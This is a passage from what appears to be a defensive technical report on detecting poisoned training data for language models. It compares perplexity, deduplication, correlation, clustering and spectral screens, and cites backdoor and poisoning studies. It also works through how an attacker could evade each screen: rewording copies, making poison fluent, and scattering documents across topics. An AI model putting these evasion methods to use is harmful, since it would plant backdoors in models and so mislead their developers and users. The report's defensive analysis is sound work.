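A perplexity filter with a moderately good AUC can still miss most poisoned text or flag much of the clean text. If the clean and poisoned scores on HotpotQA followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.760 would catch about 9% of the poisoned text at a false positive rate of 1%. To catch 90%, it would have to flag around 61% of the clean text. These percentages depend on the assumed curves, but Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also found that practical cutoffs on HotpotQA produced many false positives.

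A project can narrow the spread of perplexity scores by comparing each document only with others of its type, for instance by setting separate cutoffs for statutes, news and forum posts. This would make a strange passage in a statute easier to spot. It would not expose a poisoned news article that reads like other news articles, and a contributor can choose to put the poison in such an article.

### Scoring a document in pieces

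Cheng and colleagues address the problem of averaging by splitting each text into two chunks and scoring each one. They flag the text if the difference between the scores is unusually large in either direction, or if the higher score is unusually high. They set each cutoff so that 2.5% of the 1,000 randomly chosen texts fall beyond it.

They tested this against PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants documents in a retrieval database to produce a false answer to a particular question. The table compares their chunk method, used alone, with an ordinary filter on the whole text.

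| Question set | Whole text: recall | Whole text: false positives | Two chunks: recall | Two chunks: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.3% | 69.7% | 89.3% | 4.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 58.4% | 39.6% | 65.0% | 2.5% |
| HotpotQA | 41.3% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 4.6% |

On two of the sets, the ordinary filter flagged clean texts more often than poisoned ones. Its cutoff was evidently poor, so the table may exaggerate the benefit of splitting. Two versions of the full detector, which also checks how closely each text resembles the user's question, give a fairer comparison. The version using whole-text perplexity missed 19.0%, 42.4% and 26.4% of poisoned texts on the three sets, while the version using chunks missed 3.8%, 7.6% and 5.9%. Splitting therefore helps against this attack, whose documents often contain one passage that reads much worse than the other.

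Measuring perplexity over smaller chunks would make a short trigger easier to detect. In the earlier example of a five-token trigger in a 1,000-token document, a 50-token chunk containing the whole trigger would have a perplexity of about 87, compared with 42 for the full document. But more chunks would also mean more false alarms. If each clean chunk had an independent 1% chance of crossing the cutoff, about 18% of clean documents with 20 chunks would have at least one that did. The project would have to raise the cutoff to reduce these false alarms, which would lose some of the improvement in detection.

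These checks don't help if the poison is fluent throughout, because the scores of its two chunks, and the difference between them, resemble those of clean text. With Cheng and colleagues' settings, the three limits together flag at most about 7.5% of text that resembles the reference sample. They would flag fluent poison at the same rate, so a state could plant about 270 documents and expect 250 to pass.

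Cheng and colleagues accept that natural-looking poison may pass the perplexity test. In their tests on Natural Questions, the full detector missed only 4.8% of the poisoned texts that GPT-4 wrote and 1.7% of those that people had rewritten to look clean. But the full detector also checks how similar a text is to the user's question, which works because poison for a retrieval database has to resemble the question it targets. A training corpus arrives with no user's question to compare it with, so these results are weak evidence of how well chunk-wise perplexity alone would screen incoming training data.

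### Fluent errors and fluent nonsense

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied tools that some website owners use against AI companies' crawlers. One of them, a service called Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Human annotators found at least one defect, such as a made-up fact or broken logic, in 110 of 158 text documents. The service's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for text from FineWeb, a public training dataset made from web crawls. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to rank Poison Fountain's text above FineWeb's.

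The cleaning pipelines behind public datasets mostly use signs of quality other than perplexity, and they were no better at detecting the errors. Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb pipeline 13.0% of the time and the pipeline for C4, an older dataset, 50.8% of the time. Most of the rejections came from a single rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often.

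Some nonsense text has already reached FineWeb. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. It chooses each word according to which words followed the previous ones in a sample of real text, so phrases look plausible but whole sentences make no sense. Of the 36 Nepenthes pages that could have entered FineWeb from two of its source crawls, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found one in the released data. FineWeb's language filter had rated that page as English with a confidence of 0.985, which was reasonable because the words were English and a language filter does not test whether they make sense.

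A single page is harmless, and this was not a failure of a perplexity filter. A CCNet-style filter might have passed the page too, because a 5-gram model also scores each word using only the few before it. A neural scoring model should assign such text a higher perplexity, since it can use the rest of the page. It would have no similar advantage against Poison Fountain's errors, many of which can be detected only by someone who knows the facts.

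### Languages with little reference text

A model that has seen little text in a language gives low probabilities to many of that language's ordinary words. Clean documents then get higher and more varied perplexity scores, which makes poisoned documents harder to distinguish from them. The filter is especially likely to wrongly flag documents written in a minority dialect or a mix of languages.

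The cutoff is also less reliable. With 1,000 reference documents, a cutoff at the top 2.5% depends on the 25 highest scores. With 100 documents, it depends on only two or three, and could easily flag 1% or 5% of clean text instead of the intended 2.5%. A project cannot borrow a cutoff from a better-documented language, because a model may split the two languages into tokens quite differently. BigScience relied on native speakers to choose its cutoffs, but in a project of rival states, most of the available speakers may come from the country whose text is being screened.

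The reference text may also contain the kind of text the filter is meant to detect, such as the state media articles that Li and colleagues found among Uyghur web pages. A scoring model trained on those pages would learn official phrasing as normal language and would tend to assign low perplexity to new documents in the same style.

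## Duplicate and repeated-pattern detectors

Poisoned text is usually repetitive because a model learns a planted association only after training on many examples of it. Detectors that compare documents with one another can use this repetition, unlike a perplexity filter.

Developers already remove duplicates from most large training datasets for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages ten times less often. A state contributing data should therefore expect the project to search for duplicates, whatever other screening it does.

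### Exact matching of long passages

Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues join all the documents into one long sequence and sort its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from any position to the end, so the sorted suffixes of "banana" are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so software can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours in the list.

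They counted a passage as repeated if it was at least 50 tokens long. This rule would catch a slanted paragraph pasted into hundreds of otherwise different articles. It would miss the poison in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, where only the short trigger recurred, and probably the command that Hu and colleagues planted. The project could lower the limit to ten tokens, but it would then flag a huge number of stock phrases, legal formulas and standard greetings.

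A contributor can also defeat exact matching by changing a few words in each copy. Ordinary websites also contain such near-duplicates, though not as a deliberate way to avoid matching. Lee and colleagues found many computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements, that were identical except for place names and dates.

### Near-duplicate search with MinHash

Near-duplicate search looks for documents that have most of their wording in common. The usual measure is *Jaccard similarity*. Software lists each document's 5-grams, which are its runs of five consecutive words, and divides the number of 5-grams that two documents share by the number that appear in either:

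J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Identical documents score 1, and documents with no 5-gram in common score 0.

MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing the full lists. A hash function assigns each 5-gram an effectively random number that is the same wherever the 5-gram appears. The software keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every 5-gram in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' minimums match only if the 5-gram with that number appears in both. The chance that they match is therefore the Jaccard similarity, s.

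Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions, split into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 minimums agree in at least one bucket. With b buckets of r hashes each, the chance of a match is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With FineWeb's MinHash settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.75 have a 77% chance of being identified as duplicates. The chance is 98.8% at a similarity of 0.85 and about 5% at 0.5.

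Fairly small changes in wording produce these similarities, because changing one word alters all five 5-grams that contain it. The table shows results under FineWeb's settings for two 1,000-word documents that differ only in scattered single words.

| Words that differ | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 35 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 21% |
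| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

Changing one word in 35 is roughly enough to defeat a 50-token exact match. MinHash would still catch most such pairs, but it rarely works once one word in ten differs. Two articles that make the same argument in separately written prose might have a similarity of 0.1 or less, which gives MinHash at most about a one in seven million chance of catching them.

MinHash works better against a campaign than the chance of a single pair matching suggests, because each poisoned document can match any of the others. Suppose 250 documents share a template that supplies two-thirds of each one's 5-grams, and the rest of each document is unique. Any two of them have a similarity of 0.5 and only a 5% chance of matching. But a document will normally match some of the others if all 8 minimums in at least one of its buckets come from the template, which has a chance of 1 − (1 −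 (2/3)^8)^14, or about 43%. This chance falls to about 5% if the template supplies only half of each document's 5-grams.

A project could look for weaker resemblances by using smaller buckets. With the same 112 hashes in 28 buckets of 4, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 would match 84% of the time, but a pair at 0.3 would also match 20% of the time. False matches are particularly troublesome here because the software groups documents that match only indirectly. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that if document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster. Enough weak matches would therefore put unrelated documents in the same cluster.

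### Deleting copies and investigating them

Ordinary deduplication keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies and deletes the rest. It would reduce 250 near-copies of a poisoned document to one, even if nobody recognised the poison. This is a defence against a careless contributor, and it adds little work because the project has other reasons to deduplicate.

Some data pipelines partly undo this protection. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese web text, assigns each document kept after deduplication a weight that developers can use to repeat it during training. The weight rises with the size of its cluster of duplicates, up to a cap for very large clusters, which are usually spam or boilerplate. A planted text with a moderate number of copies would regain some of its influence if developers used the weights.

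Copies can also survive if the project searches for duplicates in each part of a corpus separately. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their web crawls, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. For one old crawl, they trained one model on the remaining text and another on the deleted text, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text did better, so they decided to search for duplicates only within each crawl. That was a good decision for general quality, but a project worried about poison should also search a state's whole contribution at once, even if it then deletes only some of the copies it finds.

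Treating repetition as evidence of an attack is harder, because so much legitimate text is repeated. Lee and colleagues found that 3.04% of documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, were near-duplicates. The creators of both datasets had already tried to remove duplicates, but in RealNews they had compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so they missed copies with different openings. One cluster in C4 contained 250,933 documents, and 279 others had more than 5,000 each. News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, and governments issue the same statement through many offices, so a cluster of 250 documents in a national corpus would be unremarkable.

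### Word counts and correlations

The simplest frequency screens count how often each word or phrase occurs in a contribution and compare the rate with that in a reference corpus. A made-up trigger string that occurs 250 times in the contribution and never in the reference corpus would stand out, but so would the names of villages, local officials and domestic products, which a foreign reference corpus is likely to lack. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase that already occurs 100,000 times in the contribution, another 250 uses raise its count by 0.25%, far less than a phrase's frequency normally differs between two countries' text.

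A correlation screen asks instead whether a word goes with a particular response. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, applied this idea to datasets in which every text has a label, such as "positive" or "negative". For each word and label they computed

z = (p̂ − p) ÷ √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

Here p is the share of all examples that have the label, n is the number of examples containing the word, and p̂ is the share of those n that have the label. A high z means the word and the label occur together more often than chance would explain. The screen removed examples containing words with extreme scores.

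When the trigger was a set of rare words, the screen caught all the poisoned examples on four datasets and wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.6% of the clean ones. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, it again caught all the poisoned examples, but the false positive rate reached 24.6% on one dataset. The third trigger was a sentence structure with no fixed words. The screen still caught between 74.1% and 99.5% of those examples, apparently because rewriting sentences to fit the structure made some words more common. In these experiments, however, 20% of the training examples were poisoned, which would be over 13,000 of the 67,349 in the film-review dataset.

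The repetition these detectors look for can disappear when the number of poisoned examples is realistic. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples in which a few harmful requests ended with a trigger word and were answered only with "Sure". The training set contained no harmful answers. With about 50 such examples, Llama models complied with up to about 80% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger. The trigger could be an unusual word such as "xylophone" or a common one such as "make".

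This example uses invented figures to show how well a correlation screen would detect this kind of poison. In it, 0.5% of clean prompts also have the answer "Sure", and a common trigger word appears in about 10% of clean prompts.

| Training set | Trigger word | Poisoned examples | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | appears only in the poison | 50 | 70 |
| 10,000 | common | 50 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | common | 50 | 2 |

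In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, more than 1,000 would exceed a z-score of 2 by chance. Adding clean text therefore hides the poison from this screen, but fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the added text does little to weaken the attack. At least in a small fine-tuning set, listing the most repeated answers would be simpler and work better on this example, because the list would show 50 identical one-word replies to harmful requests.

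Pretraining text has no labels or separate answers, so a project would have to test words for association with other words. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Even if the scores followed a bell curve, around 700 pairs would exceed a z-score of 5 by chance, and real associations, such as first names with surnames, would add many more. An attack may also spread its correlation over several ordinary words. *BITE* (2022) describes an attack that uses the same z-score to select such words one at a time. A search for a single strange string would find nothing, though each word's association with the target label would still be measurable.

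### When part of the pattern is missing

All these screens assume that the poisoned text contains whatever the trained model responds to or produces. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early counterexample, in which models that write code were trained to suggest an insecure command although none of the poisoned files contained the complete command. Each copy of a poisoned file had a different random word in one position and repeated it in a piece of code further on, so the model learned to carry the word across. When a programmer's real file had the word that completed the insecure command in the earlier position, the model could suggest the full command.

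A search for the full insecure command would have found none of the poisoned files, because they left part of it out. This omission also weakened the attack. With 160 poisoned files among 80,000, the model offered the command at least once in ten suggestions for 20.4% of test prompts, compared with 41.9% when the files contained the whole command.

The poison was also repetitive in another way, because Aghakhani and colleagues made 16 near-copies of each of ten files. They acknowledge that a near-duplicate filter could catch these but argue that an attacker could add random comment lines to make the copies less alike. By the MinHash formula, these lines would have to make up about a third of each file to reduce the chance of two copies matching to 5%. That much irrelevant text might itself attract attention, but an attacker could also start from more files and make fewer copies of each.

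Wallace and colleagues' trigger-free examples were often barely English, but Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) produced fluent ones in *SteganoBackdoor*. They began with sentences containing a trigger such as "James Bond" and had an algorithm replace words one at a time until nothing resembling the trigger was left. The algorithm accepted only replacements that kept the sentence's effect on the model. They then fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters to classify film reviews or offensive posts, with 50 poisoned examples in each training set.

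Researchers ran the poison through five screens in succession. One flagged sentences that became much more predictable when a word was deleted. The other four used the poisoned model and tested either how its predictions changed when a sentence was altered or how strongly those predictions depended on the sentence's words. The conditions favoured the defender, since the screens had access to the model under attack and the researchers put back any clean examples the screens flagged.

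In four detailed tests, 36 to 45 of the 50 poisoned examples got through all five screens, so recall was 10% to 28%. When the examples still contained the trigger, only 3 to 13 got through. Four of the screens had cutoffs that would each flag about 5% of clean text, so together they might flag almost 20% of it. The screens were therefore hardly more likely to flag a poisoned example without the trigger than a clean sentence.

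The attack remained effective after screening. Across 20 combinations of trigger, model and dataset, models trained on the remaining examples showed the planted behaviour on 56.7% to over 99% of test inputs. When the poison contained the trigger, the range was 0% to 47.7%.

None of the five screens searched for duplicates or counted words. A correlation screen could not link "James Bond" to a label if the poisoned texts don't contain the name, but the replacement words might recur often enough to be noticed. The results show that a fluent text can carry a backdoor without containing its trigger, but they don't establish whether comparing all 50 texts would expose the poison.

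The attacker must also know a lot about the model. Poison made for one model usually had almost no effect on a different one, with success rates of 3.7% to 11.2%. Xue and colleagues attribute this to differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and suggest that developers might keep theirs secret from data suppliers. Tokenizers cannot fully explain the result, because the poison also failed to transfer between the smaller and larger versions of RoBERTa, which use the same one. It did transfer between two sizes of Qwen1.5. A joint project could make this attack harder by choosing its tokenizer after all the text has arrived. It is also unclear whether the attack would work in pretraining, where a few dozen poisoned sentences would be mixed with billions of others.

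### What still has to recur

Attackers can remove repeated passages by rewording them, and the attacks above show that even the trigger or part of the planted command can be missing. The pattern that still repeats depends on the attacker's aim. Hu and colleagues' documents varied in wording, but all of them linked a trigger to the same command. Documents meant to change a belief have to keep supporting that belief. A project could therefore search for repeated claims by having a language model extract the assertions in each document and group those with the same meaning.

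Finding planted claims by their repetition is difficult because honest text repeats claims even more than it repeats wording. Textbooks restate the same facts, and every newspaper in a country reports the same election result. Suppose that software extracts five claims from each of 500 million documents, and that 1% of these 2.5 billion claims belong to assertions made 250 times each. There would be 100,000 such assertions, one of them planted. Reviewing them at one a minute would take about 1,700 hours, which a large project could manage and which is much less work than reading the documents.

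The project could shorten the list by removing assertions that also appear in the other states' text. Most of what remained would be local facts and national viewpoints, so reviewers would need to know the country well. They would also find plenty of open propaganda, which the partners may already have decided to accept. The planted claim would be easiest to spot if it were something strange, such as a rule that files mentioning a certain company require a certain command.

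None of the studies discussed here tested a claim screen, and an adaptive poisoner could get around one. For example, a campaign to make a model prefer one printer maker could praise the machines' speed in one document and their price in another. The documents would share a topic and an attitude, but no single claim. Many of them may come from a few outlets or authors, but a screen can't rely on this, because the contributing state fills in the source information and can spread the documents over many sources. A claim screen would also miss poison that contains no claims, such as random tokens or lists of numbers.

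## Embedding clustering

Embedding clustering groups documents by their approximate meaning. If a campaign's reworded documents have similar meanings, it can group them together even though MinHash would miss them.

### From text to groups

An *encoder* is the neural network that produces a text's embedding, which typically has several hundred numbers. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b lie is their cosine similarity:

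cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

Developers already embed large corpora to remove documents that repeat the same content. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes SemDeDup, which represents each document by a small language model's embedding of its last token, groups the documents by these embeddings, and compares pairs only within each group. The pipeline in *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model for manufacturing text, embeds each document in chunks, averages the chunk embeddings, and sorts the documents into 1,000 clusters. Averaging dilutes a poisoned passage, much as it does in a perplexity score, so a planted paragraph that fills one chunk of 20 supplies only a twentieth of the average.

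To turn this into a screen, a project first reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions, because near and far points are hard to tell apart in very many dimensions, and then groups them. The most common method, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats until little changes. It puts every document in a group, whereas density-based methods such as DBSCAN grow groups outward from crowded areas and leave isolated points out. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), a study of image classifiers, uses DBSCAN because it can handle groups of very unequal size and finds the number of groups itself. Both abilities would matter for detecting poison, which might form one tiny group among thousands.

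Finally, the screen flags groups that are small, tight or far from the rest. Some screens skip the grouping and score each document by its distance from the corpus average, as one detector in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) does for retrieval databases. In a national corpus, the documents furthest from the average would probably be legitimate texts in unusual genres, such as hymns or source code.

### Activation clustering

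The best-known version of the method looks inside a model trained on the suspect data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, developed it for classifiers. In their test on text, they took positive film reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" and labelled them negative. These made up 10% of the negative class. The method has six steps:

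1. Train a classifier on all the suspect data.
2. Run each training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the classifier uses to compute its answer.
3. Separate the examples by label.
4. Reduce each example's activations to 10 numbers.
5. Split the examples under each label into two groups with k-means.
6. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

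K-means produces two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the last step is to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three ways of deciding. The most reliable was to train a new classifier without one of the groups and then have it label that group. If the group contains the poisoned reviews, a classifier trained without their signature will classify them as positive, contradicting the labels they were given. Comparing the groups' sizes takes less computation. Poisoned classes usually split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one, while clean classes split more evenly (70 to 30 at worst). The third way uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the two groups are. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones scored higher, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

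The method identified every poisoned review without flagging a clean one, and did almost as well on images of handwritten digits. It relied heavily on the trained model's representations. When the researchers clustered the digit images' raw pixels instead, with 10% of each class poisoned, the F1 score fell from nearly 100% to 15.8%. (F1 combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.) The text result is less impressive because a simple word count would also have found a signature repeated in a tenth of the negative reviews.

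Activation clustering relies on *latent separability*, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a model's internal representations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) offers two explanations for why this often holds in image classifiers. The first is that a trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image to change the model's answer, so the model learns an unusually strong response to it. The second is that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, and nothing in training pushes the model to represent the two kinds of example alike.

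Qi and colleagues built attacks that deliberately break the assumption, but it can also fail when nobody tries to break it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a single-pixel trigger that left poisoned and clean images poorly separated. A project cannot avoid the problem by making no assumptions, because, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out, finding backdoored examples is not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack.

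### What a general-purpose encoder groups together

An ingestion screen has to run before the main training, so the obvious choice is an existing encoder that has never been trained on the contribution. Such an encoder has learned no special response to the trigger, so it groups documents by topic, genre and style. A poisoned football report would be grouped with other football reports. *K2-V2* (2025) used clustering in this way to sort its language model's pretraining text into 17 broad topics, and Tilde used it to sort Russian text into 200.

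Such an encoder would still be useful for screening labeled data. It would probably place a glowing review signed "travelerthehorse" near other glowing reviews, so a negative label on that review would be suspicious. This check doesn't work on pretraining text, which has no labels.

A project could instead quarantine the contribution and train a trial model on it, but activation clustering is less precise on models that generate text. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden states used by CUBE, a later method of the same type, on a question-answering set with 10% poison. The clean examples formed two separate groups, and so did the poisoned ones. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that CUBE caught 98% to 100% of the poison in four such sets, with F1 scores of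 31% to 71%. At 10% poison, those scores imply that it also flagged roughly 9% to 48% of the clean examples.

Wu and colleagues cluster gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how training on it would adjust the model's parameters, and software can compute it from an existing model without training on the suspect data. Gradients therefore reflect an example's effect on training, which a general-purpose encoder's embeddings do not capture. The method splits the gradients into two groups and discards the smaller one. In their own tests it caught nearly all the poison, but it assumes that the data contains some.

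### Poisoned answers that form tight groups

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result for clustering fine-tuning data without training a model on it, in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*. They poisoned two translation datasets and a question-answering dataset. Each poisoned example had a trigger in the prompt and a fixed unwanted sentence, such as "Get out of my way!", in the response.

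Their detector first has a small reference model answer every prompt. It then splits the dataset's response into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also appears in the reference answer. If any sentence scores below 10%, the detector flags the example as suspicious. It represents each suspicious response by its word counts, giving more weight to words that few other responses contain, and uses k-means to sort the responses into up to ten groups. It treats the most spread-out group as clean and the others as poison. These word-count vectors are simpler than neural embeddings and record wording rather than meaning.

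The main tests poisoned 1%, 2% or 5% of the examples, depending on the trigger, and recall was between 95.9% and 99.8%. The false positive rate rounded to 0.0%, and models trained on the remaining examples never showed the planted behaviour. The reference model contributed a lot to these results. The table shows how clustering performed without it on 10,000 translation examples, across three types of trigger.

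| Share poisoned | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.8% to 99.7% | 23.2% to 43.8% |
| 2% | 33.1% to 98.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 97.8% to 98.8% | 0% |

When 1% of the examples were poisoned, the reference check removed about 85% of the clean examples before clustering. That raised the poison's share of the remaining data to about 6%, a level at which clustering works well. The false positives disappeared, although recall for one trigger was still only 65.4%. In the same study, recall for the gradient method of Wu and colleagues ranged from 34% to 100%.

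When Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran their detector on datasets with no poison, it flagged 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples. Its rule accepts only one group as clean, so it tends to reject some examples even when none are poisoned. A state that had sent nothing harmful could have almost a tenth of its text rejected and come under suspicion.

The poisoned responses formed tight groups because they all contained the same sentence, which a list of the most frequent sentences would also reveal. Poison worded in varied ways would have less similar word counts. The reference check is also hard to apply to pretraining text. A news story can continue in far more ways than a text can be translated well, so a mismatch with the reference model's continuation would be weak evidence of poisoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of judging responses to open-ended tasks is unsolved.

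### A claim of robustness to adaptive attacks

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that still works when an attacker tries to hide poison inside a model's representations. The detector checks inputs to a finished classifier that already has a backdoor, rather than screening training data, and it needs a set of trusted clean examples for comparison.

The detector combines two measures. The first is the distance between the model's representation of an input and the average for clean inputs, adjusted for how much clean inputs normally vary in each direction. The second is how far a single direction dominates the changes in that representation from layer to layer, which is useful because a trigger may push it persistently one way. The cutoff is set to reject about 5% of clean inputs.

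Poisoned examples made up 20% of the classifiers' training data. Across three datasets, four triggers and four models, the detector had an average AUC of 0.981. It caught 93.7% of inputs containing a trigger and wrongly rejected 5.9% of clean ones. It did worse in some cases, such as when the model was BERT and the trigger was a sentence structure, where it caught only 56% of triggered film reviews.

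In the adaptive test, Hu, Ding and colleagues pushed the poisoned examples' representations towards those of clean examples. They then used the detector's flags to train the backdoor out of the model. After this repair, the attack success rate was between 0% and 12.3%, compared with 0.2% to 5.8% when the attacker had not adapted. But they ran this test only on BERT and film reviews, and they reported how the repaired model behaved, not how many poisoned inputs the detector caught. Qi and colleagues note that attacks of this kind generally assume control over the training process. A state that can only choose the text it contributes lacks that control, so the test is poor evidence about such a contributor.

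### Honest clusters

Honest repetition is as much of a problem for clustering as it is for duplicate detectors, because it produces many small, tight groups. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million near-duplicate clusters that were each a single pair. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) reports a large group of news texts built from one template, which gave the share of a medical provider's patients who had filled a prescription for antibiotics or opioids. Recipes, tax forms and notices of local road closures would form similar groups in any national corpus.

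Removing near-duplicates before clustering helps only partly. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes copies with similar wording before it clusters web text by embedding, but still produces highly redundant clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents. *D4* (2023) also removes documents with near-identical embeddings and then clusters again, so that fewer groups form around templates. A project that did this would need to keep a record of what it removed, since the deletions could include a tight group of poisoned documents.

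There is also no natural cutoff for how tight a group must be to count as suspicious. *CuraWeb* notes that the same similarity score can mean very different degrees of resemblance with different encoders. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) embedded 190 million educational web texts and found that close neighbours became more common as the collection grew, eventually faster than trends fitted to smaller samples had predicted. A cutoff chosen on a pilot delivery would therefore flag more unpoisoned text in the full delivery.

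### One topic or 250

Poisoned documents written for retrieval databases often form a single group. In *GuardRAG* (2026), a clustering method put all the poisoned documents retrieved for a question into one cluster in 862 of 900 cases. The documents in each set had to share a topic because they were written to influence the answer to one question. Even with this constraint, *CamoDocs* (2026) presents an attack whose documents are spread out in the embedding space. A contributor of training data has more freedom, because training documents do not have to match anyone's question.

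Suppose a state sends 500 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the project sorts them into 50,000 topics, the number of clusters that *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) used for a very large image collection. The average topic then has 10,000 documents. The poisoned documents would make up 2.5% of an average topic if they were all in it, but if the state puts one in each of 250 topics, there is no group to find.

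A simplified model shows what happens to the similarities. Treat each embedding as a sum of unrelated parts, and suppose that the topic accounts for half of its squared length. In the poisoned documents, a shared planted message accounts for another tenth. The rest is peculiar to each document. The similarity of two documents is then the sum of the shares they have in common:

| Pair of documents | Cosine similarity |
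|---|---|
| Two poisoned, same topic | 0.6 |
| One poisoned and one clean, same topic | 0.5 |
| Two poisoned, different topics | 0.1 |
| Two clean, different topics | 0 |

If the poisoned documents are all on one topic, they are slightly closer to one another than to the clean documents around them, so clustering that topic again might separate them. If they are scattered across topics, each one is much closer to 10,000 clean documents than to the other poisoned documents.

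The shared message still affects the embeddings, however. The project could subtract each topic's average embedding and compare what remains, which would raise the similarity between scattered poisoned documents from 0.1 to 0.2. Whether that is enough depends on how clean documents vary. If their remaining differences were random across 768 dimensions, a common embedding size, fewer than ten of the 500 million documents would reach a similarity of 0.2 with a given poisoned document by chance. About 125 of the other poisoned documents would reach it, so the campaign would stand out. But clean documents also share house styles, regions and periods. If these left only about 100 independent directions of variation, some 11 million clean documents would reach 0.2 and hide the campaign. A short trigger in a long document would also be harder to detect, because it would account for far less than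 a tenth of the embedding. A defender who already knew what the poison had in common could search for it directly, as Wallace and colleagues did with a known trigger phrase.

Existing tests have used much higher shares of poisoned text than in this example. Zhao and colleagues found that CUBE and Wu and colleagues' gradient method did poorly when 5% or less of a fine-tuning set was poisoned. The lowest share they tested was 1%, which is 20,000 times the share of the 250 documents here.

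A second encoder would not cluster scattered documents either. *TRIS* (2026) uses one to check retrieved passages, because attackers tune passages to the encoder that a database is known to use. This may expose tuned text, but a poisoned document that is really about football should land among football articles under any good encoder.

Scattering constrains the attacker. An instruction to run a certain command fits into software notes but would look strange in a recipe, and the more text a document spends on its cover topic, the less room it has for the planted message. None of these studies measured how much these constraints weaken an attack. A state with a message about a disputed border may not need to scatter it, because its corpus will already contain thousands of genuine articles on the subject, and 250 more in the same style would not form a separate group.

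## Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) developed the spectral signature method for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Like activation clustering, it relies on latent separability, meaning that a trained model represents poisoned and clean training examples differently. Activation clustering sorts these representations into groups, while the spectral signature method looks for a direction in which they vary widely. A few poisoned examples that lie far from the clean ones increase the variation in their direction, which can reveal which examples are poisoned.

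### The algorithm

The method has six steps:

1. Train a model on all the suspect data.
2. Run each training example through it and record a representation, such as the activations of a late layer.
3. Within each class, subtract the average representation from every example's own.
4. Find the top singular vector, which is the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
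6. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class and train a new model on the rest.

The defender must decide how many examples to remove. Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and remove 1.5 times that many.

Suppose a model represents each document by two numbers. Eight clean documents lie at the corners of a rectangle, two at each of (±3, ±1), and two poisoned documents lie above it at (0, 10). The average of all ten is (0, 2). After subtracting it, the squared vertical positions add up to 168 and the squared horizontal positions to 72. The top singular vector is therefore vertical, and each document's score is its squared vertical distance from the average.

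| Documents | Position | Position minus average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (3, −1) | (3, −3) | 9 |
| 2 clean | (−3, −1) | (−3, −3) | 9 |
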